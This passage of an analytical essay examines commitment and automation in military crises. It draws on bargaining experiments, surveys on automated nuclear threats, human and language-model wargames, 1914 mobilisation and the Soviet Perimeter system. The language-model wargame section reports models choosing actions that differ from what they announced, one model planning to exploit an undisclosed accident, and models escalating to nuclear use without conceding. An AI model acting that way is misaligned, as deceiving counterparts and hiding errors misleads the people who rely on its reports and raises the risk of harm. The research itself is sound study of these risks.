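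People can also commit by hiring someone to negotiate under instructions. Poulsen (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, recounts an experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) in which players could send delegates into a take-it-or-leave-it game. A responder could write a contract that paid her delegate only for bringing back the largest possible share, and the proposer could read it. Responders with delegates got 48.8% of the money, compared with 39.2% without them. None of them wrote the most aggressive contract and, like the students in Jena, they used the power to commit mainly to get about half.

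Proposers also gained from using delegates, although in theory they did not need them. Fershtman and Gneezy explained this by saying that the delegate served as a hostage. If the responder rejected a low offer, neither the proposer nor the delegate was paid, and responders were less willing to reject an offer when doing so would also punish a bystander. An uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard to serve as a hostage, so a rival might be more willing to fire on it than on a crewed ship in the same position under the same orders.

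### A commitment that nobody sees

Poulsen's own experiment tested one of Schelling's tactics, in which a bargainer gains an advantage by making himself impossible to reach. The 254 participants in Copenhagen played in pairs for 15 rounds. In each round, a first mover demanded a share of 100 points, and then a second mover did the same. If the demands added up to more than 100, neither player got anything.

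A second mover who sees the first demand is in a weak position, because if the first mover has asked for 60, her best reply is to ask for 40. If she can't see the demand, and the first mover knows this, they are in effect choosing at the same time, and the obvious demand is half each. In the main version of the game, second movers decided in advance whether to see the first demand, and first movers learned of that decision before making their demands.

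More than 60% of second movers chose to look in the early rounds, but fewer than 15% did by the end. Those who refused to look averaged about 46 points, compared with 31 for those who looked. First movers showed almost no resentment at the tactic. In 382 encounters with a second mover who had refused to look, only five demanded more than half. Poulsen attributes the slow learning to the everyday habit of treating information as useful. A government in its first crisis with automated forces might keep its receivers on out of the same habit, even if a game-theoretic analysis favored switching them off.

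In another version, first movers did not find out whether second movers were looking. Second movers still refused to look in about 18% of these encounters, which led to large losses.

| Second mover refuses to look | First mover's average demand | Second mover's average demand | Share of the points the pair earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mover knows | 49.6 | 50.2 | 92% |
| First mover does not know | 59.9 | 49.0 | 45% |

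The second movers demanded about half in both cases. The difference came from the first movers, who asked for more when they thought the other side could still adjust. The same error occurs on a larger scale in *Dr. Strangelove*. A rival that still expects a navy to give way will push harder than it would if it knew the navy could not back down.

The experiment shows that unseen commitments do harm even when only one side makes them. Only one player in each pair could commit, so it does not show what happens when both sides commit before hearing from each other. Announcing a lockout would have removed the problem in Poulsen's game, where messages arrived immediately and nobody could lie.

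### Escalating one step at a time

A military crisis often builds through many small decisions. Economists at Nottingham University Business School compared a single round of chicken with a four-round "escalation game". In each round, players could back down or carry on, and the gap between the winner's payoff and the loser's grew with each round. The last round had the same payoffs as the single-round game. According to the University of Nottingham (2011), 37% of players carried on in the single-round game, compared with 79% of those who reached the last round of the longer one.

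The university describes these players as having crashed, but a crash requires both players to carry on. If partners chose independently, about 14% of the single-round games and 62% of the longer games that reached the last round would have ended in a crash.

The comparison also involves two different groups. Anyone inclined to back down had three chances to do so before the last round, so the players who remained were more stubborn than average. Suppose 37% of people always carry on and the rest always back down in the last round or earlier. If 16% of those who always back down were still playing when the last round began, 79% of the remaining players would carry on, even if escalation had changed nobody's mind.

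Selection is probably not the whole explanation. *Escalation Bargaining*, the working paper on the experiment, reports that players reached outcomes that left both worse off than necessary significantly more often than in an equivalent game of chicken. This is inconsistent with the paper's analysis of rational play. Also, a player who has seen an opponent carry on three times should expect the opponent to do so again, which in chicken is a reason to back down.

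Swee-Hoon Chuah, one of the economists, offers a psychological explanation in the University of Nottingham's *The long road to nowhere*. She compares the players to the frog in the story that stays in slowly heated water until it boils, because they get used to each small increase in risk but might have refused the whole increase at once. She also suggests people in a long standoff come to believe that others will think less of them if they waver, and recommends bringing in a third party who has nothing to prove.

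Unlike the leaders in Fearon's model, the players in Nottingham had no voters to face. If getting used to danger is enough to keep people in a contest, a government could stay in a crisis until it can no longer back down safely, even if it has not staked its reputation on anything.

In *Elicitation effects in a multi-stage bargaining experiment*, Chuah, Hoffmann and Larner (2014) also compared players who made each decision as it came up with players who planned their moves before meeting an opponent. They report that those who decided as they went along made significantly more decisions that led to failure. This counts in favour of automation, since writing a rule for a machine means deciding in advance, when nobody is angry or afraid of losing face.

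However, the players who planned ahead could include a point at which they would back down. A naval programmer could likewise instruct vessels to turn round if the other fleet was still approaching after six hours, but a lockout has no such instruction. An admiral who switches on a lockout after a week of confrontation is also more like a player deciding in the last round than one who planned ahead. Automation would give the benefit of calm planning only if people chose the rule before the crisis and did not change it afterwards.

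### An automated nuclear threat

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports three survey experiments with British citizens and Members of Parliament. The experiments tested whether people are more afraid of a threat when a machine will carry it out, which money games cannot test. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has a duty to defend. Vladimir Putin publicly warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there.

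Every participant first read an ambiguous version of the warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. They then read an explicit version, in which Russia would launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO had crossed the line. The explicit threat took two forms: either Putin kept control of the decision, or artificial intelligence would launch the weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected the attack. In the scenario, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that the order or the automated system was in place.

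The first study surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023. Explicit threats of either form had a clear effect. After an explicit threat, 56% of respondents thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 35% after the ambiguous warning. Support for crossing the line was 45% after an explicit threat and 54% after the ambiguous warning.

Participants put the chance of a nuclear strike 12.3 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin would decide. Under the automated threat, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% under the human-controlled threat.

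Some of this may have come from the wording, which told people that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, whereas a real system might have an override. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that wording for their second study, of about 1,060 members of the public in February 2024. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

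The third study used the same milder wording with 117 MPs in October 2024. Each MP read both explicit threats in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one in all three studies.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (0.6 points) |
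| Willingness to cross the line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (1.6 points) |

The advantage of automation is inconsistent. In the second public sample, people found the automated threat more credible but were not clearly less willing to defy it. MPs were less willing to defy it but did not find it more credible. They put the chance of a nuclear strike at about 39% whether a person or a machine made the decision.

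The result for MPs is also fairly fragile. On the full seven-point scale, automating the threat increased their opposition to crossing the line by only 0.18 points, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 25 if automation had no effect. Most of the increase in opposition came from making the threat explicit. Compared with the ambiguous warning, the human-controlled threat increased opposition by 0.39 points and the automated one by 0.56.

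Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two reasons why MPs might give way to an automated threat even if they find it no more believable than a human one. They may be less sure of their estimates when a machine is involved, and prefer a limited loss to an unknown chance of catastrophe. They may also think that voters would more readily forgive a retreat in the face of an unprecedented machine, which would then serve as the kind of excuse that Schelling describes. In both cases, automation could help the side making the threat without convincing anyone that it had given up the ability to back down.

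Many respondents accepted a risk far above the 10% at which a government should yield over the shoal. In the first public sample, 45% supported crossing the line after an explicit threat, although most of the sample thought a nuclear strike would be more likely than not if the line were crossed. Some may have thought abandoning an ally was almost as bad as a nuclear strike, in which case their payoffs differed from the admirals'. Others may have been bolder than they would be in a crisis, since supporting an attack in a survey has no consequences.

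### Whether people fear an accident

Members of the public thought that an automated system was more likely than Putin to launch a nuclear weapon by mistake, even if NATO never crossed the line. MPs' estimates of this risk did not differ significantly, at 26% with Putin in control and 28% with an automated system. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have more faith in the testing a state would do before switching on such a system. They also argue that fear of an accident might make an automated threat more effective, because nuclear brinkmanship works by raising the perceived risk.

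That argument holds only if backing down reduces the risk. The survey asked about a mistaken launch when NATO has not crossed the line, and a faulty machine could make that mistake whether NATO had backed down or was still deliberating. Backing down would reduce the risk if it ended the crisis sooner and led Russia to switch the machine off. If Russia meant to leave it running for years, the public's fear of accidents might instead increase support for destroying the machine or building better defences.

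The first study found some evidence of a longer-term reaction. Explicit threats made people see Russia as more dangerous, increased support for significantly higher defence spending, and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. An automated threat did not have significantly larger effects of this kind than a human-controlled one, perhaps because concern was already high. A government already planning an explicit nuclear threat might therefore see little extra political disadvantage in automating it. It would still fear losing control of its own weapons, but respondents were asked only about the other side's automated system.

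In all three studies, only Russia automates. NATO hears about the system before it acts, intelligence agencies confirm that it is real, and British respondents are free to choose restraint. They are in the same position as South when it learns at once that North's vessels are locked. The survey therefore tests whether the first side to commit can make a free opponent give way, and finds that committing first gives a modest and uneven advantage. It doesn't measure what the MPs would have wanted if NATO's own response had already been automatic when Putin made his announcement, or whether Russia's example would make them want a similar system for Britain.

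Neither laboratory game combined binding commitments with a prize that only one side could win. In Jena, both sides could bind themselves before either knew what the other had done, but they were sharing money. In Nottingham, only one player could win and a clash was the worst result, but either player could still back down in the last round. A closer test would let two teams irrevocably commit their forces over something only one of them could hold, and delay the news of each commitment. Researchers could vary the delay and see whether the second team still stopped in time. They could not make the teams fear a battle as a government would, and students with a few euros at stake might be much readier to commit their vessels than a minister responsible for a fleet.

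## Wargames with human players and with language models

In a wargame, players act as governments or commanders in an invented crisis, and rules or umpires decide the results of their moves. Only Russia could automate in the survey on automated threats, but in a wargame both sides can hand decisions to machines and then react to each other. Human players used machine autonomy to signal resolve in one such game, and in another they refused to let a machine fire without approval. Language models playing national leaders seldom backed down when a rival threatened them with nuclear weapons. These games did not test irrevocable commitments by both sides to stand firm, so they can't show how often two such commitments would collide.

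### Using autonomy to signal resolve

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame whose players controlled AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict. The players put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment. The machines acted so quickly that the conflict escalated inadvertently.

The use of settings as signals and the unintended escalation happened during play, but RAND's other conclusions are interpretations and are more tentative. RAND suggests that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker security commitment. It also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially those of de-escalation.

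An autonomy setting is a weaker commitment than a lockout if a commander can lower it again. It is closer to the whisky and dark glasses of Kahn's driver, because a higher setting makes a clash more likely but not certain. But a commander who chooses a high setting to impress a rival has less time to correct a mistake.

The danger grows when both sides send this signal. Suppose a force on its highest setting opens fire by mistake on 1% of days. If only North uses that setting, the chance of at least one mistake in a 30-day standoff is 26%, and South's officers can still ask what happened before they shoot back. If both sides use it, the chance rises to 45%, and the machines on the side fired upon may shoot back before anyone can ask what happened.

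*Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026) discusses former Pentagon official Paul Scharre's comparison with the "flash crash" of 2010. Trading programs reacted to one another so quickly that the Dow Jones share index lost 9% before human traders realised what was happening. Share prices recovered just as quickly, but a navy could not replace lost ships that fast.

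A signal sent through autonomy settings may also fail to reach anyone who can interpret it. If North reduces its vessels' autonomy to show that it wants to talk, South's admiral might understand the gesture, but South's vessels might respond only to the distance and speed of North's ships and fire anyway.

The suggestion that crewed systems deter better than uncrewed ones is consistent with the bargaining experiment in which hired delegates served as hostages. A navy that replaces its crews with machines may make its response more certain but lose the protection that crews provide as hostages.

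RAND calls its report exploratory. A wargame of this kind can show that fast machines may cause unintended escalation, but not how often they would. The designers' interests also shape what a game can reveal. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, has designed games about the dangers of trusting AI too much, according to RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). A game that gives people the chance to trust machines too much can help show how things might go wrong, but it is a poor guide to how likely that is.

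To measure the effect of speed, researchers would have to compare the same game played with fast and slow systems. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a series of games from early 2023 that used a similar randomised design, with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. The organisers varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, not the speed of the weapons, so the games tested how players reacted to a rival's automation.

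### An AI-enabled defence system in a Taiwan crisis

In autumn 2025, Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran a wargame about a crisis over Taiwan. The journalist Joshua Keating took part and described the game for Vox in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). His group of political staffers and China specialists played the vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission and had to advise President Xi Jinping.

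The crisis begins in May 2026, when the United States announces a package of anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles for Taiwan. China orders large military exercises, and the United States sends an aircraft carrier to lead exercises with Australian and Japanese forces. A Chinese maritime militia then fires on an American helicopter but kills no one.

At this point the commander of the Chinese naval force asks to switch on a new AI hub that can coordinate the defences of every ship in the region. The hub can tell friend from foe, fire in response to threats, and choose actions within China's rules of engagement. It has never been in combat, and it was 95% accurate in tests. If that means one decision in twenty is wrong, and the errors are independent, at least one error is more likely than not within the first 14 decisions.

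Keating's group decided to use the hub but to require a human order before it fired. A few days later in the scenario, the hub malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing some people aboard. American ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that Donald Trump was close to declaring a formal alliance with Taiwan and stationing troops there.

The hub fired even though the group had kept a person in the loop, so the organisers had apparently scripted the malfunction. The game therefore isn't evidence that delegating to a machine causes such accidents. But it does show how a safeguard might make an accident harder to explain, because if the Americans knew that the hub needed a human order to fire, they would have more reason to suspect that somebody had given one.

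All the groups in the game kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. This counts against the idea that governments will rush to give up the ability to back down. The argument for the hub was its speed, since it could react in seconds and save ships from an attack. To use it as a commitment, the players would have had to remove the need for a human order and convince the Americans that they had done so.

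RAND's players were willing to use higher autonomy as a signal, but they were already in a conflict. The Hoover players were still trying to avoid one and knew that the system was unproven. They also risked little by being cautious, because a slow response in a wargame loses no real ships. A commander who has just lost a ship to a missile might judge the same 95% accuracy differently.

*AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, records an earlier Hoover game on a similar problem, in which people from government, the military, industry and academia had to decide how to use a new AI tool as tensions rose over Taiwan. Repeating one kind of scenario makes it easier to compare groups, but it doesn't show what players would do in a dispute with lower stakes, such as one over fishing rights.

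### Language models as national leaders

Human games are slow and expensive to repeat, so researchers have also used language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as players. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues reported that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. OODA Loop's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* describes games that Jacquelyn Schneider, one of Rivera's co-authors, ran with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama-2 Chat. Almost all of these models, now several generations old, tended to turn crises into shooting wars.

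Payne's 2026 study used newer models and gave them more time to learn about each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The games lasted 329 turns in total.

In every turn, each model first assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and each learned what the other had announced and done only after the turn ended. The options ranged from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that escalated further in a turn usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

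The table gives the main results. The first two rows leave out the games that models played against themselves.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Turns in which its action matched its announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |

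Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. That figure may include some games in which nuclear weapons were only threatened, because his scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited nuclear strike. In one game, Claude's stated reason for choosing this threat was that it stopped short of nuclear use. Three games included all-out nuclear war.

The models had eight ways to concede, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and never chose any of them. The mildest action they took was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of all choices. After one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be anything from an announcement to a strike, the other de-escalated 25% of the time. When the action had crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use, the figure fell to 18%.

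With the payoffs at the shoal, a lockout beats ordinary chicken only if the rival yields more than 90% of the time. Against a rival that yielded 25% of the time, a navy that locked its vessels would average −7.25, compared with −1 for giving way. The comparison is rough. Leaders in Payne's games could withdraw their threats, so the other side had less reason to yield than it would against a lockout. But Payne counts a mere reduction in violence as de-escalation, and a navy that sends fewer vessels to the shoal has not yielded it.

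A model could also yield in effect, without choosing a concession, if it kept losing ground and didn't hit back. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually answered aggression with restraint and lost to both rivals. When it played a copy of itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side did more than hint at nuclear weapons, even though one was slowly losing territory.

### Threats, bluffs and deadlines

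Payne found explicit reasoning about commitment in 85% of Claude's games, 71% of Gemini's and 62% of GPT-5.2's. But the models' announcements did not bind them. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low. At escalation levels around the first use of nuclear weapons, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Claude's opponents could see this pattern in the record of past turns, but they did not adapt to it.

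Gemini relied more on seeming reckless, and described unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns. This worked less well than Claude's tactic. Gemini's opponents distrusted its announcements but did not reliably give way.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when a game had a deadline. It crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game, it repeatedly announced strong action and then did less than it had announced, for 18 turns. In the next turn, it chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes. Gemini had just forecast a conventional mobilisation, because GPT-5.2 had so often failed to carry out its threats.

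Poulsen's bargainers made a similar error when they demanded more from people without knowing that those people could no longer adjust. Gemini's opponent could still choose, but the deadline had changed what it would do. Two fleets due to meet at dawn also have a deadline, so a navy that has watched its rival back down all night may be wrong to expect the same in the last hour.

The games also included accidents, which gave each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more severe. Only the side responsible knew that it was an accident. Because nuclear actions were so common, 86% of games had at least one accident. In both cases where GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less extreme action that an accident then escalated. In the third case, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

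Some models tried to exploit their accidents. After one accident, Gemini wrote that its opponent probably now overestimated its willingness to take risks, and that Gemini would use this to secure its gains. Payne set the odds of an accident, so the games don't measure how often real systems would fail. But they show that players may prefer to keep quiet about an accident even when admitting it could calm the crisis.

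### Whether the models were playing chicken

Unlike chicken, Payne's game allowed one side to win a clash. Under its rules, the game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war in the same turn. Otherwise, even if both used nuclear weapons, one would still win on territory. Every game played had a winner. A model playing to win therefore had much less reason to avoid a clash than an admiral at the shoal would.

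The instructions also made yielding look disastrous. In one scenario, backing down would cause allies to defect. In another, the side that hesitated faced annihilation, and in a third, defeat meant prison or execution for the country's leaders. A leader might then prefer fighting to giving way, and the game would no longer be chicken. The models may have refused to concede as much because of the scenarios as because of their own tendencies.

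Payne compares the structure of his game to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He also describes his earlier study with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions in that game. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and punished those who cheated, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results. These habits don't fully carry over to chicken. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to cheating is to cheat as well, but in chicken the best reply to a driver who won't swerve is to swerve. A model that had learned to punish every aggressor could therefore do well in the prisoner's dilemma but collide with such a driver in chicken.

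Researchers could check for this by giving a model the payoffs for the shoal many times and comparing how often it stood firm with the mixed equilibrium of one time in ten. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) recommends comparing models with calculated equilibria.

They also note that every copy of a model has the same biases, which matters if two navies use the same model. Suppose a model stands firm in one crisis out of ten, depending on how it reads the situation. Two unrelated models that each did this would both stand firm in 1% of crises. Two copies that read every situation the same way would both stand firm in 10%, because they would always make the same choice. The two navies' copies would have different information and instructions, so the true figure would probably lie in between.

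Payne's three games between identical models are consistent with this concern, but they are too few to test it. The two Claudes reached the nuclear level by the fourth turn and their game ended after seven turns, while the two GPT-5.2s played cautiously for 40 turns. The Claudes believed each other's threats, and Payne suggests that high mutual credibility can speed up a conflict. But the GPT-5.2s also found each other credible, and the two pairs played different scenarios.

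No person could overrule the models in any of the 21 games, and in that respect each game resembled a meeting of two of the Universal Schelling Machines that Payne imagined in 2019. But a government that hands every decision to a machine has not necessarily committed itself to standing firm, because the machine may yield. The models made a new choice every turn, so two that clashed in one turn could both pull back in the next.

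Researchers could run the test suggested for human teams on language models, again making commitments binding and delaying when the other side learns of them. For example, each model could choose to fix its actions for the next five turns, and its opponent could learn of the commitment one turn later. Researchers could then let the models read each other's instructions before choosing, as in program equilibrium, and see whether their commitments clashed less often.

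Human teams could play a historical version. Anderson and colleagues discuss an imaginary Cuban Missile Crisis in which President Kennedy tells the Soviet Union that his ships will automatically fire on anything that crosses the blockade. Keating asks whether the other side would trust that assurance. In a wargame, a Soviet team could decide whether to trust it and could also automate a convoy to keep sailing.

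### Why the models escalate

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result from Payne's when they let models set their own aims. Their scenario was a long-standing border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. In the first version, the models carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red had instructions to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

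League and Dawson suspect that a game's goals matter more than the model's character. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom they cite, instead blame the training texts, which contain much about coercion and little about de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and accept that they can't settle the matter. Their players also described their moves freely, while Payne's chose from a list, and either difference could explain the results.

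They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and how players choose their moves. This would be cheap compared with human games. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that refusing to use AI for such analysis would mean relying on narrower evidence and smaller samples. But more runs don't correct a bias present in every run, a problem League and Dawson compare to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

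Models may also repeat history when they should be responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. Payne's scenarios carry a similar risk because he based his two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One leader is a young, Harvard-educated president, and the other is an unpredictable party veteran of humble origins. A model trained on histories of the Cold War could easily recognise them as Kennedy and Khrushchev.

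Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently after reading the same profiles, and kept their habits whichever side they played. This is good evidence that the historical setting did not determine the results, but it doesn't show that a model would act the same way if it took the crisis to be real. The states were fictional and nobody could die, so a model that recognised it was in an exercise might treat a nuclear strike as just another move. Human players also know they are in a game, but they bring to it the fears and professional habits they would have in a crisis. An essay in War on the Rocks makes this point by describing wargame data as fundamentally human.

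Comparisons between people and models are still limited. Payne cites one in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were also very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Keating reports that other researchers have got less escalatory advice by changing the models' instructions. Payne warns that 21 games are too few to establish all of his findings firmly, and that newer models may behave differently.

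Instructions matter for automated forces even if no language model ever commands a fleet. A navy that tells its system to win the shoal may get more aggressive behavior than one that tells the same software to keep the peace. If League and Dawson are right, two governments could each choose a model that had behaved cautiously in tests and still send their fleets into battle, because each had given its model the goal of winning.

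## The historical record: 1914 and the Cold War

There is no known case of autonomous forces bringing two states into conflict. The closest precedents are older procedures that, once started, continued with few further decisions. In 1914 these were mobilisation plans, which called up reservists and sent them to the frontier by train. In the Cold War they were plans for firing nuclear missiles when a country's leaders had only minutes to decide or were already dead. Unlike wargame players, the people who ran these procedures knew that the deaths would be real.

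### What mobilisation required

The crisis of July 1914 began after an assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, on 28 June. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and meant to punish it, with German support. Russia backed Serbia, and France backed Russia.

Each power had to mobilise before it could fight a major war. German planners calculated that mobilisation would take 20,800 trains, according to Ham's *War by train timetable*. A government could hardly write a new train schedule during a crisis, so if it mobilised, it would probably have to use the one it already had.

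The German war plan, which historians usually call the Schlieffen Plan, relied on Germany mobilising faster than Russia. Most of the army would try to defeat France before the Russian army was ready, while a small force held the east. Zuber, in *The Schlieffen Plan Debate 1999-2011*, disputes that this was ever the real German war plan. But German generals in 1914 clearly felt that Russian preparations were putting them at a disadvantage. On 28 July Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, wrote in a memorandum that the military situation was becoming "from day to day more unfavorable" (*New Light on 1914?*, Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017).

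Russia's plan had no such deadline. Its army could mobilise and then wait at the frontier while diplomats talked, but Germany could not wait too without giving up its attack on France. Under the safer conditional rule at the strait, a fleet turned back if the other side was bound first. The German plan amounted to the opposite rule, because it required Germany to attack if Russia mobilised, starting with France.

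### The last week of July

| Step | When the other side learned of it | Could leaders still stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 July: Russia decides on secret preparations for war | Germany warned Russia on 26 July | Yes |
| 29 July: Russia mobilises against Austria-Hungary only | The same day | Yes |
| 30 July: Russia orders general mobilisation | 31 July | Russia's army could wait, but Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stand down |
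| 1 August: Germany mobilises and declares war on Russia | At once | Hardly, since the plan led straight to an attack in the west |

News of each Russian step reached Germany within a day or two, but German officials had expected Russia to bluff and took longer to believe it was serious. On 30 July, according to a Bavarian diplomat, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg was still not sure whether Russia was bluffing. The detection lag for Russia's intentions was therefore five or six days.

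Russia had tried to make the lag longer. A Russian document from 1912 recommended clever negotiations to lull the enemy while the army got ready. On 29 July the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. The next day France urged Russia to say it was slowing its preparations while continuing them. Governments hide their preparations like this in a speed race, whereas a government trying to win a game of chicken would have made sure Berlin knew about all of them.

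Some orders were reversible. On the evening of 29 July, Tsar Nicholas II cancelled the general mobilisation he had just approved and settled for a partial one. His generals objected that a partial mobilisation would disrupt a later general one, and the next afternoon he agreed to general mobilisation again. On 1 August, Kaiser Wilhelm II briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, and he told Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise such a deployment. In 1913, his staff had stopped updating its plan for a main deployment in the east.

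### Timetables or choices

The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote in *War by Timetable* (1969) that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". According to the National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, he traced the outbreak to schedules that existed long before the crisis. If he is right, governments were locked into war by schedules that nobody had planned as commitments. Two navies that automated their vessels for speed would be in a similar position if they discovered during a crisis that neither could recall them.

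Marc Trachtenberg, whose essay is the subject of the 2017 exchange, doubts that leaders lost control in this way. He points out that Russia would have had no reason to hide its preparations if it had thought them safe. Its leaders went ahead knowing that Germany would be under pressure to act before the preparations went too far. He also argues that one can't treat diplomacy and military pressure as separate processes, because without the risk of war there would have been little serious diplomacy to interrupt. Bethmann dropped his hard line only when he learned of Russia's partial mobilisation. At three the next morning, he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated settlement.

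Trachtenberg concedes that it is largely correct to say Russia's general mobilisation cut off a political process that might have ended in agreement. Bethmann changed course early on 30 July and Berlin heard of the general mobilisation on 31 July, so the chance of agreement lasted little more than a day. On 31 July the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was ready to tell France and Russia that Britain would stay out if they rejected a reasonable German proposal. Luigi Albertini, an earlier historian of the crisis, thought Grey had probably not yet drafted his telegram when news of the Russian mobilisation reached Berlin. Schelling's buyer and seller, who bargain by post, could miss a deal in the same way.

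Trachtenberg reads Russia's mobilisation as a deliberate risk. If so, it was closer to showing up visibly drunk for a game of chicken than to throwing away the steering wheel. Such a risk can backfire in a way that the game leaves out, because the payoffs in chicken stay the same however determined the rival is. In 1914, Russian resolve may have made yielding look worse to Germany, since a hostile Russia would be harder to fight later. Moltke had said that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies but would not be in two or three years. Bethmann later admitted that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war".

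Trachtenberg finds similar thinking in Paris, where a senior general wrote on 30 July that France would never find a better strategic occasion. In the same exchange, Dale Copeland replies that the parallel is misleading. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, while France and Russia mobilised only because they thought war was days away. If Copeland is right, Germany was not playing chicken, and slower timetables might only have postponed the war.

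Confidence in attacking may also have pushed governments towards war. Van Evera (1984) argues that Europeans increasingly expected attackers to win short, decisive wars, even as machine guns, barbed wire and railways were strengthening defenders. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each side's aggression encourages the other's when attacking first brings a large advantage and war does little harm. The model fits 1914 imperfectly, because Moltke had predicted as early as 1905 that a war with France would be long and would exhaust both countries.

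A modest version of Taylor's claim holds despite these objections. Leaders chose to risk war, and some may have wanted it, but their plans gave anyone who had second thoughts roughly one day to act on them.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

Soviet engineers devised Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, in the 1970s to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains how it fitted into the launch procedure. In peacetime, Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If an alarm came, the top political and military leaders would hold a conference call and could send a preliminary command, which made a launch possible but did not order one. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether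 to retaliate.

The preliminary command also allowed a reserve command post to order a launch by itself. The post first had to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded and that it had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. Perimeter's command missiles could then transmit the order directly to the silos, bypassing everyone in between.

In most accounts of the Soviet Dead Hand system, people in a bunker make the final launch decision. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a lower-level official who receives launch authority, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes one man with a launch button, and Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* mentions three duty officers. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, reports that declassified interviews with former Soviet officials raise the possibility of a fully automatic system,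 though some of the evidence casts doubt on whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

Podvig gives a firmer answer, based on Soviet documents. In the 1980s, officials discussed an automatic mode that Moscow would switch on in a period of tension and disclose to the adversary. The idea did not win enough support among the leadership, and the system never operated that way. The proposal had both parts of an effective commitment, a response that nobody could stop and a warning to the other side. The Soviet Union instead kept a person in charge of the system and did not tell the Americans about it.

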